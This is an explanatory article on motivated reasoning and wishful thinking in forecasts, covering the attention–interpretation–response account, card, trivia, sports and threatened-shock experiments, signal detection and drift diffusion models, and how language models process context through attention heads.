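# Attention, interpretation and response as separate sources of motivated reasoning in people and language models

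## What are the three stages at which a wish can bias a conclusion?

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a conclusion biases their thinking towards it, whatever the evidence supports. Psychologists have looked for this in voters, patients, gamblers and sports fans. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can also be pushed towards an answer by something other than the evidence. One account from psychology identifies three stages at which a wish can bias a conclusion: attention, interpretation and response.

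Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether Company A or Company B will win a large contract, and she will receive $1,000 if A wins. She has no influence over the decision. She may look mainly for A's strengths, such as its long history and many employees. She may find a report that A has recently laid off staff and decide that it counts for little. Or she may search widely, weigh everything fairly, judge the odds to be even, and still predict A. She gives the same answer in all three cases, so someone who heard only that answer couldn't tell how she reached it.

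The example of the two companies and the $1,000, and most of the three-stage account, come from *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review by the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2007).

### Wishes, forecasts and overoptimism

Motivated reasoning can affect almost any judgement. People who do badly on a test tend to rate it as less valid, and people find a research claim less convincing when it implies something bad about their own health. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is motivated reasoning in which wanting an outcome raises the expectation that it will happen. The forecaster shows this bias if the promise of $1,000 raises her estimate of A's chances.

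The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusion they want only as far as they can build a reasonable justification for it. Krizan and Windschitl treated forecasts separately because, they suggested, forecasters face a further restraint in usually knowing that they will find out whether they were right. Someone who dismisses an unflattering personality test may never have to face the error, but a forecaster who has talked herself into believing the contract will go to A will be both wrong and disappointed if it goes to B. Strong evidence for motivated reasoning in general therefore does not settle whether wishes bias forecasts, and the meta-analysis in the same article had mixed results.

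Overoptimism is a forecast that is rosier than the facts warrant, whatever the cause, so it need not come from a wish. A person may underestimate her risk of a disease because nobody has told her what makes people vulnerable to it. A roulette player may expect red because black has come up five times in a row, which is a mistake about chance. Some people choose high numbers on a probability scale too often, for welcome and unwelcome events alike.

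A match between hopes and expectations does not prove that the hopes caused the expectations. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A voter who knows good things about a candidate may both like him and expect him to do well, and some voters start to support a candidate because they expect him to win.

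To show a desirability bias, an experimenter has to change only what people wish for. For the forecaster, this means a comparison with people who read the same material about A and B but have no money at stake. Even that comparison can mislead. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) describes an experiment on World Cup football in which Maya Bar-Hillel, David Budescu and Moty Amar promised participants money if a particular team won. The participants then gave that team better chances, as wishful thinking would predict. In a follow-up, the researchers offered no money and merely singled out a team on the questionnaire, which produced a similar rise. The promise of money had also drawn attention to the team. One way round the problem is to vary the size of the reward as well as its presence.

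The definition leaves out outcomes that a person can influence. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so her higher expectation of winning may be sound.

### The dispassionate thinker

Krizan and Windschitl first described a thinker who has no wish, so that they could find where a wish could enter. Drawing on similar earlier proposals, they divided this thinker's work into evidence search, evidence evaluation and response formation.

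During evidence search, she considers a wide range of evidence for and against each outcome, some from memory and some from the sources around her. Which evidence she considers depends partly on what she believes is relevant and partly on what happens to be prominent. In the contract case, she would look up the record of both companies and not stop at the first encouraging fact about A.

During evidence evaluation, she weighs each piece of evidence by its importance and reliability. If the layoffs report turns out to rest on a rumour, she discounts it, and she would discount a rumour about B just as heavily. If a piece of evidence does not satisfy her, she may go back to look for more, so the stages overlap in practice.

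Response formation has two steps. A forecaster first settles on an expectation, then translates it into the form the question requires, such as a percentage, a phrase like "fairly likely", or the name of one company. If she thinks the odds are even, she can report 50%. But if she has to name a winner, her assessment doesn't favor either name, so her choice has to depend on something else.

The dispassionate thinker treats evidence for and against A equally throughout, and her wishes don't affect how she turns an internal assessment into a stated one. Each stage can therefore fail in its own way.

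Later summaries of the account usually call the stages attention, interpretation and response. In *Neural correlates of wishful thinking*, a brain-imaging study of football forecasts, Aue, Nusbaum and Cacioppo (2012) asked along these lines whether wishful thinking rests on selective attention or on later processes such as weighting evidence or forming a response. The word "attention" can suggest something narrower than Krizan and Windschitl's evidence search. The attention stage includes where a forecaster looks, which files she opens, what she recalls and when she decides she has read enough.

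### Nine ways for a wish to act

Krizan and Windschitl then listed nine mechanisms by which a wish might change a forecast and assigned each to the stage where they expected its main effect. The table applies them to the forecaster who will profit if A wins.

| Stage | Mechanism | What happens | Effect on optimism about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Valence priming | A acquires a pleasant association, so A's good points come to mind more easily | Raises it |
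| Attention | Negativity bias | Bad news about A becomes more unpleasant and therefore more prominent | Lowers it |
| Attention | Repeated simulation | She keeps imagining A's victory, or keeps imagining its defeat | Either |
| Attention | Confirmation bias | She looks for evidence that A will win | Raises it |
| Attention | Focalism | She thinks about A, good and bad, and neglects B | Either |
| Interpretation | Differential scrutiny | She accepts good news about A quickly and picks bad news apart | Raises it |
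| Interpretation | Enhanced accuracy | With money at stake, she considers more evidence and weighs it more carefully | Either |
| Response | Strategic optimism | She adopts a high expectation because it is useful to her | Raises it |
| Response | Strategic pessimism | She adopts a low expectation to soften a possible disappointment | Lowers it |

In 2007 most of these were proposals. Psychologists had studied several of them in other kinds of judgement, but few experiments had tested whether wishes influence forecasts through them.

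Confirmation bias and focalism are easy to confuse, but they lead a forecaster to search for different facts. With a confirmation bias, she searches for facts that support the claim "A will win", including weaknesses of B. With focalism, she searches for facts about A, whether or not they favor it. She then rates A's chances too highly when both companies are excellent, because she forgets how good B is, and too low when both are poor. Krizan and Windschitl's extreme example is a promise of a million dollars if a Honduran wins an Olympic medal in figure skating. The promise would make people think harder about Honduras and its climate, which might well make them less hopeful.

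They also had some direct evidence for focalism. In their own experiment, participants were put in pairs and told that their teammate would compete at trivia against someone from another pair, and that they would earn more if the teammate won. They then estimated each competitor's chances in ten easy categories, such as fast food chains, and ten hard ones, such as baroque music. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate in the easy categories and too pessimistic in the hard ones. Across all twenty categories, the wish had no overall effect on their estimates.

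A study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez illustrates differential scrutiny. Participants tested themselves for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. Some believed that the deficiency was bad for them, and others believed that it was of no consequence. Those who thought it was bad took longer to decide that their result was complete, were more likely to repeat the test and thought it less accurate. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this double standard as asking "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Surprise also makes people look harder, and a participant who feels well has some reason to be surprised by bad news about her health, so an experiment on scrutiny has to separate the effect of unwelcome news from the effect of unexpected news.

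The same complication applies to mechanisms other than scrutiny, because hardly any of them needs a wish to trigger it. Someone with no stake in the contract who is asked how likely A is to win will also tend to think about A and neglect B, simply because the question names A. Krizan and Windschitl call this focalism motivated only when the wish for A causes it, rather than the wording of the question.

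Enhanced accuracy differs from the others. Krizan and Windschitl mark it in their diagram as able to raise or lower optimism, but in their text they describe it as having no direction of its own. High stakes make the forecaster more careful, so she moves her estimate to whatever the evidence supports.

The placement of the response-stage entries is less certain than the table suggests. Studies of strategic pessimism have found, for example, that students short of money were more pessimistic than better-off students about receiving an extra university bill. The poorer students may have assessed the chances fairly and then shaded their answer, or they may have looked for reasons to expect the worst, in which case the bias would have begun much earlier. Strategic optimism is also harder to apply to the contract case, because high hopes can help people who are able to act on them, by keeping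 them at a task, but the forecaster can do nothing for A.

Her third option, predicting A after judging the odds to be even, has no good match in the table. Krizan and Windschitl did not claim that their list was complete, and Windschitl later worked on an account that fits better. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022) call it biased guessing in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. On this account, people often assess evidence with little bias, but when a prediction feels like a guess, they tend to guess in favour of what they want. The forecaster has not deceived herself about either company, but she had to make a prediction and guessed A.

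### Biases that cancel and biases that add up

Five of the nine mechanisms can make a person less hopeful about the thing she wants, so a wish may act strongly at two stages without changing her answer. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence would give A a 50% chance, but the forecaster reads selectively and arrives at 60%, then braces for disappointment and reports 50%. A researcher who compared her with an unpaid forecaster would find no difference and might conclude that the money had no effect.

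The size of the reward could change how much each stage contributes to the bias. Krizan and Windschitl imagined a contest between two teams in which participants stand to gain nothing, $1 or $50 if a particular team wins. One dollar is enough to make people favor that team, and so perhaps to change what information they look for, but it is too little for them to brace for disappointment. At $50, the fear of disappointment may begin to affect their forecasts. People might then search in an equally one-sided way for both amounts but state different forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl therefore urged researchers to measure the steps in between, for instance by tracking which pieces of information people look at and for how long, because an average effect on the final answer can hide such differences.

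Biases at different stages can also push the same way. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and AI*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that confirmation bias acts at several stages of thought and so compounds when the thinking is complex, which means that measured effects understate the problem. The forecaster, for example, might read mostly about A's strengths, distrust the one bad report, and then round a slight preference up to a firm prediction. Whether biases cancel or compound depends on which mechanisms are at work and in which direction, and we can't tell this from the final answer.

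### A fourth mechanism for vision

Research on wishful seeing, the idea that people's wishes affect what they perceive, has added another candidate, the perceptual set. This is a state of readiness in which associations are already active before an object comes into view and guide the visual system once it appears. Like valence priming, it works through associations and doesn't require a decision to look for something.

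In *See what you want to see*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) showed participants ambiguous figures, including one that looks like either a horse or a seal. Before the figure appeared, participants learned that one category, say farm animals, would get them a glass of orange juice and that the other would get them an unpleasant vegetable drink. In one of the studies, participants who would get juice for farm animals recognised "saddle", "stallion" and "pasture" as words faster than those who would get the vegetable drink. The idea of a farm animal was already active, which may have made the horse easier to see.

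Perceptual set is hard to place among the three stages. The viewer has not chosen between pieces of evidence, since she is looking straight at the only figure there is, and she has not considered how far to trust it. The forecaster's work has no close parallel, because she reads reports at her own pace and can go back to them.

### How a language model answers

Suppose someone gives the forecaster's task to a language model. She pastes in both companies' records and the report on A's layoffs, says she hopes A will win, and asks which company will. This text, any standing instructions from the model's developer, and any earlier conversation make up the model's context. The model works from this context and from what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

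Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, the running internal state at each position in the text. The model consists of many layers, one after another. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, roughly as follows:

new state = old state + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward network adds

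Because layers add to the stream, a much later layer can still use something that an early one wrote. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention heads carry information between positions, so the state at the word "win", near the end of the question, can take in something from the word "layoffs" several paragraphs earlier.

*Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* describes the calculation inside a single head. The head multiplies the state at each position by three tables of numbers, which yield a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines a weight, and the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights. For position *i* the result is

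output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

where *vⱼ* is the value at position *j* and *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that position *i* gives to it. The weights for each position sum to one. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to get the next one. Many current models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model also produces this text one token at a time, and the text becomes part of the context, so the attention heads can draw on it while the model writes its final answer.

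The word "attention" has now appeared in two different senses. In the three-stage account, it means the selection of evidence, whereas an attention head in a language model moves information. A large weight on the layoffs report shows only that the head is copying something from that position. Depending on other parts of the model, the report may then have a decisive effect on the conclusion or a trivial one. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020), a review of all three fields, notes that the relation between biological and machine attention is not always clear. The two also differ in when they operate. Neuroscientists have long looked for a single point at which the brain selects what to process, as *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) recounts, but a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, applies attention in every layer. Its heads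 are active both when the model processes the report on A's layoffs and when it writes the name of the company it predicts will win.

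## At which stage do people's wishes bias their forecasts?

Psychologists have tested the effect of wishes on forecasts mainly with packs of cards. The experimenter tells participants what share of a pack is marked, and either promises them money or threatens them with a fine if the next card drawn is marked. Participants then either predict whether the card will be marked or state the probability that it will be. Their answer affects neither the draw nor the money they gain or lose, so the stakes give them no reason to change it.

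In 1951, R. W. Marks introduced this design, which psychologists call the marked-card paradigm. She tested children with packs that contained some picture cards. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Two years later, F. W. Irwin found a weaker effect among undergraduates. In his study, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points.

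The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants might be saying what they hoped for, since nothing required them to separate their hopes from their expectations. Later experimenters asked participants to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy, and the bias mostly remained. In one of these experiments, though, it appeared only when exactly half the cards in the pack were marked.

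### The 2007 meta-analysis

Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results of these games of chance. For predictions, the odds ratio across 12 samples with 841 adults was 2.26, where 1 would mean that the wish made no difference. People would produce a ratio of about that size if, for example, they predicted a marked card 40% of the time when it would cost them money and 60% of the time when it would win them money. Krizan and Windschitl left out the children in Marks's study, whose odds ratio of 15.9 was far from all the others.

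By contrast, participants showed almost no average bias towards optimism when they gave a probability or rated their confidence. Across nine samples with 286 people, the odds ratio was 1.01, and about half the individual effects were pessimistic. Paying participants for accuracy made no significant difference to either result, but there were too few studies to rule out an effect.

Some experimenters asked for bets instead, and participants tended to bet more on cards they wanted, at least when half the pack was marked. These bets are hard to interpret, because people may avoid betting on a card that would cost them money if drawn, even if they don't think it any less likely.

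Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on more realistic events, such as contests between people, all of which measured judgments of likelihood. They could calculate effects for five. The average was *g* = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. The effects ranged from −0.21 in the trivia contest between teammates and opponents to 1.30 in a darts game for which Paul Price had divided participants arbitrarily into two teams. In another of the five, William Klein promised participants $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimation game. The prize raised their estimates of that contestant's chances only if they had first learned who won the opening round, perhaps because the wish could bias their estimates only when they had some evidence.

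None of the realistic experiments had collected plain predictions, so the 2007 data could show that predictions and likelihood judgments differ for cards, but not whether they also differ for contests, elections or contracts.

### What known odds can reveal

The card results point to the response stage. Everyone receives the same evidence, a single number, so there is nothing to search for and little to interpret. If a promised reward had made four marked cards in ten seem like more than four, people should have stated higher probabilities as well as making more hopeful predictions. Only their predictions changed, which suggests that their wishes influenced them after they had assessed the odds.

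A wish should affect predictions most when half the pack is marked, because the participant is then in the same position as the forecaster who judges the odds to be even. In the pooled data, the odds ratio was largest for these packs, at 4.26, compared with 2.55 when one card in ten was marked, but the differences between packs were not statistically significant.

But a participant who has just heard that half the cards are marked can also say "50%" without consulting her own expectation. Krizan and Windschitl suggested that repeating the known odds in this way may have overridden any influence of the wish, and that people may also feel more accountable for a number because it sounds like the answer to a mathematics question. The lack of an effect on probabilities is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The card experiments are good at detecting bias at the response stage but poor at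 detecting it at other stages.

### Biased guessing

In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) set out to separate four possible explanations for the effect of wishes on predictions in the card game. The first was an artefact of the older studies, in which the experimenter knew which cards paid and asked for the predictions aloud, and so may have hinted at the hopeful answer. The second was biased evaluation, in which people overestimate the odds of a welcome card. The third, drawn from signal detection theory, was a biased threshold, in which people judge the odds correctly but need less support to predict something welcome. Their own proposal was biased guessing, which, unlike a biased threshold, should appear only when a prediction feels arbitrary.

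To remove the artefact, they first had a computer tell each participant the stakes out of the experimenter's sight. Each of 30 packs held ten cards, and each card had one of two marks, such as Z or Y. Between three and seven of the cards had the mark that, if drawn, would earn the participant $1, cost her $1 or do neither. She also earned 25 cents for every correct prediction. The bias remained, and it was largest when the pack was split evenly between the two marks.

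Next they replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A participant might, for example, win $1 if the true answer was the blue whale, whichever animal they chose. Biased evaluation should be at least as strong here, because a vague idea about whales is easier to distort than a count of cards. A lower threshold for accepting welcome answers should also have as much effect as before. Biased guessing should largely disappear, because most people have some inkling of the answer and would have to contradict it.

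The table gives the percentage of responses that favoured the card or answer with money attached.

| Task | Would earn $1 | No stake | Would cost $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, prediction (first experiment) | 68.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 57.9 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Nearly impossible trivia questions | 48.3 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| Cards, choice between two marks (fourth experiment) | 72.3 | 48.2 | 37.7 |
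| Cards, likelihood on a sliding scale (fourth experiment) | 54.2 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

The bias was not significant for ordinary trivia questions. It returned when the researchers added questions that almost nobody could answer, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. When participants later gave probabilities for these questions, they answered "50%" in 71% of cases.

In the fourth experiment, some participants chose between the two marks and others answered on a scale from "definitely" one mark to "definitely" the other. The wish affected the scale answers much less than the choices. The experimenter had already drawn the card, face down, when participants answered. The outcome was therefore already settled, as it is for trivia questions, so that can't explain the contrast with trivia.

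In a final experiment, the same people gave their "statistical assessment" and their "hunch or intuition" on separate scales, and only the hunches were biased. The instructions encouraged guessing but did not suggest guessing optimistically, so participants might just as well have guessed pessimistically.

These results fit biased guessing better than biased evaluation, but the samples were small, with 15 people in each of the first two card groups. The effect on the likelihood scale was close to significant (*p* = .08). Answers to ordinary trivia questions leaned in the hopeful direction both times the researchers used them, by about 6 and 9 percentage points, so the researchers may have missed a modest bias. Biased guessing also predicts that the bias should differ between ordinary and nearly impossible questions, but the difference was not significant.

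### Is chance necessary?

Under the guessing account, people should make more wishful predictions when the outcome depends more on chance. If a preferred card has a 40% chance of being drawn, someone can predict it and still expect to be right fairly often, whereas a trivia answer is either true or false.

In their 2022 experiments, Windschitl and colleagues tested this with toy car races. Participants belonged to the blue or the yellow team and could earn a snack if their team's cars won often enough. They inspected and handled each pair of cars before predicting the winner. Some races were on smooth tracks and others on a board covered with bumps and posts, which made upsets more common.

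When the two cars looked equally fast, participants predicted a yellow win 75% of the time if they were on the yellow team and 43% if they were on the blue team. The difference was much smaller when one car was clearly better, as the guessing account predicts. However, the obstacles did not increase the bias, even though participants recognised that races with obstacles depended more on chance.

The researchers then used a computer game in which two robots each brought a grid of coloured squares. Participants saw the grids for four seconds and predicted which robot would win. In one version the robot with more squares of a given colour won, so chance played no part. Even then, a robot's side alone shifted predictions by about 13 percentage points in favour of the participant's own robot. When the game instead counted a randomly chosen eighth of each grid, the shift rose to about 20 points.

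People evidently make wishful predictions even when the outcome isn't random and they don't find the question impossible. The robot game also reopens the question of which stage their wishes bias. Participants knew which robot they wanted to win before they saw the grids, and they had too little time to count. They may have guessed in their robot's favour when unsure, or they may have misjudged the colours, and we can't tell which from their predictions alone.

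### Predictions and likelihood judgments with the same two options

Another weakness of the card experiments was that people usually make predictions by choosing between two options but judge likelihood on a whole scale, so the scale might have reduced their bias in likelihood judgments. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues removed that difference and used real sporting contests, for which nobody supplied the odds.

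In one study, 269 students watched about six minutes of a college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each of them a team, and they would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one team ahead by a point. Some students then predicted which team would win, and others judged which team was more likely to win. Of those who made a prediction, 75% picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged likelihood.

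The two questions logically call for the same answer, but Park and colleagues argue that they feel different because a prediction leaves more room for a hunch. They had some direct evidence for this. When 101 people imagined a co-worker asking about a close football match, they rated "Which team will win?" as more of a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?", though the difference was modest (3.34 against 2.88 on a five-point scale).

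A second contest was an obstacle race in which one athlete, Hobie, kept a narrow lead over another, Cody. Participants would do a pleasant task if their assigned athlete won and a dull writing task if he lost. Among those assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% said he was more likely to win. On a six-point likelihood scale the figure was 40%, so having more response options made little difference. Those assigned to Hobie mostly favoured him whichever question they answered, since he was already ahead. In a further study, the gap between predictions and likelihood judgements persisted after the researchers removed the word "more" from the likelihood question.

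Everyone watched the contest before learning which question they would answer, so up to that point the two groups must have selected and weighed the evidence in the same way, apart from random differences. The gap between them therefore probably arose at the response stage. Park and colleagues note, however, that the question might have prompted people to recall the contest, and that those making a prediction might have searched their memories more selectively.

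This comparison measures only the part of the bias that depends on the question. A bias that entered earlier would affect both groups and cancel out when the researchers subtracted one group's result from the other's. The race data show signs of such a bias. Even on the two-option likelihood question, 44% of Cody's supporters favoured Cody, against 15% of Hobie's supporters. These participants knew beforehand that they would make a forecast, and Park and colleagues suggest that this may have biased how they took in the race. The basketball viewers did not know beforehand, and their likelihood judgments showed no bias.

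### Choosing what to read

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose what evidence participants saw. This controls the comparison but prevents wishes from biasing forecasts at the attention stage. By contrast, the forecaster in the contract case can choose which reports to open.

Windschitl, Scherer and colleagues examined that stage in *Why So Confident?* (2013), a set of studies on selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that supports a favoured conclusion. Participants chose what further information to read about possible outcomes, and the researchers used money to make an outcome more or less desirable. Participants tended to choose information that supported an outcome when they stood to gain money from it, and chose less of that information when they stood to lose money. Their choices were linked to how likely they later judged the outcome to be.

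A wish can therefore bias likelihood judgments indirectly. Someone might gather evidence one-sidedly and then report honestly what it suggests. A card player who has already heard the odds has no chance to gather evidence this way. However, the evidence that reading affected judgment is weaker than the evidence that money affected reading, because participants chose their own material and may have differed in other ways too.

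### Threatened shocks and losses

A more recent series of experiments found wishful thinking where the card studies suggest there should be little. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) showed people patterns and asked which of two types they had seen, one of which could lead to something unpleasant. In the first experiment, 60 participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. If the patch tilted in the direction linked to danger, they had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the chance of a shock, and they could earn money by being accurate.

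Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the drop in accuracy when the pattern was dangerous. The dangerous tilt changed during the session, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the drop. Participants were right about 72% of the time on safe patterns and 69% on dangerous ones. In three further experiments the threat was a loss of money, and the drop ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 participants, average accuracy fell from 78% to 70%.

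The drop was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. It also grew with difficulty when participants had to combine eight patches shown in succession, and when they had to decide whether there were more blue or red dots.

Paying people more for accuracy usually didn't reduce wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, raising the prize from €1 to €20 did not significantly reduce the bias. In the dot task, however, participants could look for up to 40 seconds and count, and higher pay reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. Careful people can apparently reduce the ambiguity that makes wishful thinking possible, provided the task lets them keep collecting evidence.

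The shock experiment also measured belief by having participants rate their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%, under a payment rule that made honest reporting the best strategy. The threat affected these ratings about as much as it affected accuracy, which is hard to explain by guessing alone. A participant who couldn't read the pattern and just named the safe tilt could have reported 50% confidence, and her stated belief would then have shown no bias. But participants gave their ratings after committing to an answer, and may have convinced themselves that it was right.

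The shift in belief was small. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. The later experiments with monetary losses, which produced the largest drop in accuracy, recorded only a choice between two options, the kind of response in which Park and colleagues also found the most bias.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less when we compare results on the same measure. Wishes affect choices between two outcomes in both. The results differ for stated probabilities, which hardly changed in the card games but did change under the threat of a shock.

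Ambiguity is the most convincing explanation for that difference. A tilted patch that vanishes after a seventh of a second is far more open to interpretation than "five cards in ten", which is almost unambiguous. Engelmann and colleagues varied the difficulty of the patterns, and the bias grew with difficulty in each of their first four experiments. The results with toy cars and impossible trivia questions also fit this explanation, since people followed their wishes more readily when the evidence didn't clearly favour one side.

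Engelmann and colleagues put more weight on the threat. Earlier laboratory work mostly offered people gains and produced mixed results. In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, they described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain, and found wishful thinking for losses and pessimism for gains. People who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking. Yet raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious without significantly increasing their wishful thinking, so wishful thinking doesn't simply rise with anxiety. A threat also can't be necessary for wishful predictions in general, because card players favoured a card that would earn them $1 over one that would earn them nothing.

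Feedback may also matter, although none of these experiments tested it directly. Unlike most forecasters, participants in the shock experiment seldom found out whether they were right. They were not told whether individual answers were correct, and because two in three dangerous patterns brought no shock, eight seconds without one was only weak evidence that the pattern was safe. Participants could therefore go through most trials without having a comforting belief contradicted.

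To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary three things in the same study: whether people see known odds or an ambiguous pattern, whether they face a gain or a loss, and whether they give a prediction or a probability. If ambiguity matters more, stated probabilities should shift for ambiguous patterns even when people stand only to gain. If the threat matters more, they should shift mainly for losses. The pessimism about gains in the fifth experiment favours the threat explanation. However, players in the toy-car and robot games made hopeful predictions when a snack or a skipped chore was at stake, and the games did not show whether the players believed those predictions.

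## How can a biased perception be told from a biased answer?

Players in the robot game may have misjudged the squares or merely guessed, and the same doubt arises whenever someone reports what she sees. A tennis player may call her opponent's shot out because it looked out to her, or she may have seen only a blur and given the answer she wanted. In the first case her wish had acted by the interpretation stage, and in the second it acted at the response stage.

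Psychologists have two mathematical models for telling a biased perception from a biased answer. One uses the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the other also uses the time people take to answer. Neither is conclusive, so some researchers have added another measurement, such as brain scans or eye tracking.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes a judge who sorts cases into two kinds, such as trials with a target and trials without one. Each case produces an internal signal whose strength varies at random. The signal is stronger on average when there is a target, but a faint target can still produce a weaker signal than no target. The judge reports a target whenever the signal exceeds a cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion.

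Her hit rate, H, is the share of targets to which she says yes. Her false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of empty trials to which she says yes. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, and a measure of the criterion, *c*:

*d′* = z(H) − z(FA)

*c* = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average signals for the two kinds of case. The distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages is *c*, which is zero for a judge with no leaning, negative for one who says yes readily, and positive for one who is reluctant to say yes.

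The formulas can be derived by placing zero midway between the two average signals, so that the signal averages *d′*/2 when the target is present and −*d′*/2 when it is absent. If the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one in both cases, then z(H) = *d′*/2 − *c* and z(FA) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(FA) = *d′*, and adding them gives z(H) + z(FA) = −2*c*.

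*Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) provides figures for a worked example. Sixteen people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button when they detected a square. In some blocks, the researchers told participants to detect as many squares as possible and fined them for misses. In other blocks, the researchers told participants to press only if they were really certain and fined them for false alarms. The table treats the median counts across participants as if they came from one person.

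| | "As many as possible" | "Only if certain" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,206 of 1,392 (86.6%) | 980 of 1,399 (70.1%) |
| False alarms | 65 of 420 (15.5%) | 12 of 504 (2.4%) |
| z(H) | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| z(FA) | −1.02 | −1.98 |
| *d′* | 2.13 | 2.51 |
| *c* | −0.05 | 0.73 |

People's sensitivity was slightly higher under the cautious instruction, even though they were right only about 77% of the time, compared with 86% under the other. They missed more squares because they demanded more evidence before pressing the button, so judging their ability by accuracy alone would be misleading. The same arithmetic works for any judge who sorts cases into two kinds, including a language model labelling statements true or false.

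### What a shifted criterion leaves open

Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015) that it is a mistake to treat *d′* as the measure of perception and *c* as the measure of how people choose to answer. They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards.

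Suppose an observer sorts 5 cm and 7 cm lines into short and long. Her impressions of length vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and she says "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. She says "long" to about 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones. Adding outward tails to the ends of the lines makes each one look 0.8 cm longer to her. She keeps the same rule but now says "long" to 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones.

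Another observer sees the lines correctly despite the tails, but has become readier to say "long" and does so for anything over 5.2 cm. Her rates are also 93% and 43%. Both observers have a *d′* of 1.67 and a *c* of −0.67, so we cannot tell from their answers which of them is under the illusion.

Witt and colleagues confirmed this with ten simulated observers who made 1,000 judgments each. When they simulated the illusion as a change in apparent length, *c* changed and *d′* did not. Simulating a change in the observers' answering rule gave similar values. They also listed published studies that had misinterpreted such results. One had concluded from a change in *c* alone that a sound affects people's decisions about whether two moving objects bounce off each other, but not what they see.

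This argument applies when people tell two kinds of stimulus apart and the bias affects both. If a person instead has to say whether a faint light appeared, and her wish makes real lights look brighter but doesn't change how darkness looks, the wish moves only one of the two averages and so changes *d′*. Most experiments on wishes ask people to choose between two visible things, such as a left and a right tilt. In the threatened-shock experiment, for instance, people could have become less accurate on dangerous patterns because those patterns looked safer or because they were reluctant to name them.

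### Adding time

Signal detection theory treats a judgment as a single comparison. The drift diffusion model describes how the judgment develops. Noisy evidence builds up from a starting point between two thresholds, one for each answer, until it reaches one of them. In each short interval *dt*, the running total changes as follows:

change = *v* × *dt* + random noise

The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed and direction of the build-up. A clear image gives a steep drift towards the correct answer, and an ambiguous one gives a drift near zero. The answer depends on which threshold the total reaches. The reaction time is the time the total takes to reach that threshold, plus the time needed to register the image and press a key.

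Wanting one answer could move the starting point closer to it, so that the person needs less evidence to give it. It could also bias the drift, so that the total moves towards that answer faster than the evidence warrants. Either change can produce the same choices. In the simplest version of the model, if the evidence favours neither answer, someone who starts 55% of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one will finish at the upper one 55% of the time. Someone who starts in the middle with a slight upward drift can finish there just as often.

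Reaction times help to distinguish a head start from a biased drift. A head start affects quick decisions most, because evidence and noise outweigh it in long ones. A biased drift acts for as long as the decision lasts, so it affects slow answers too.

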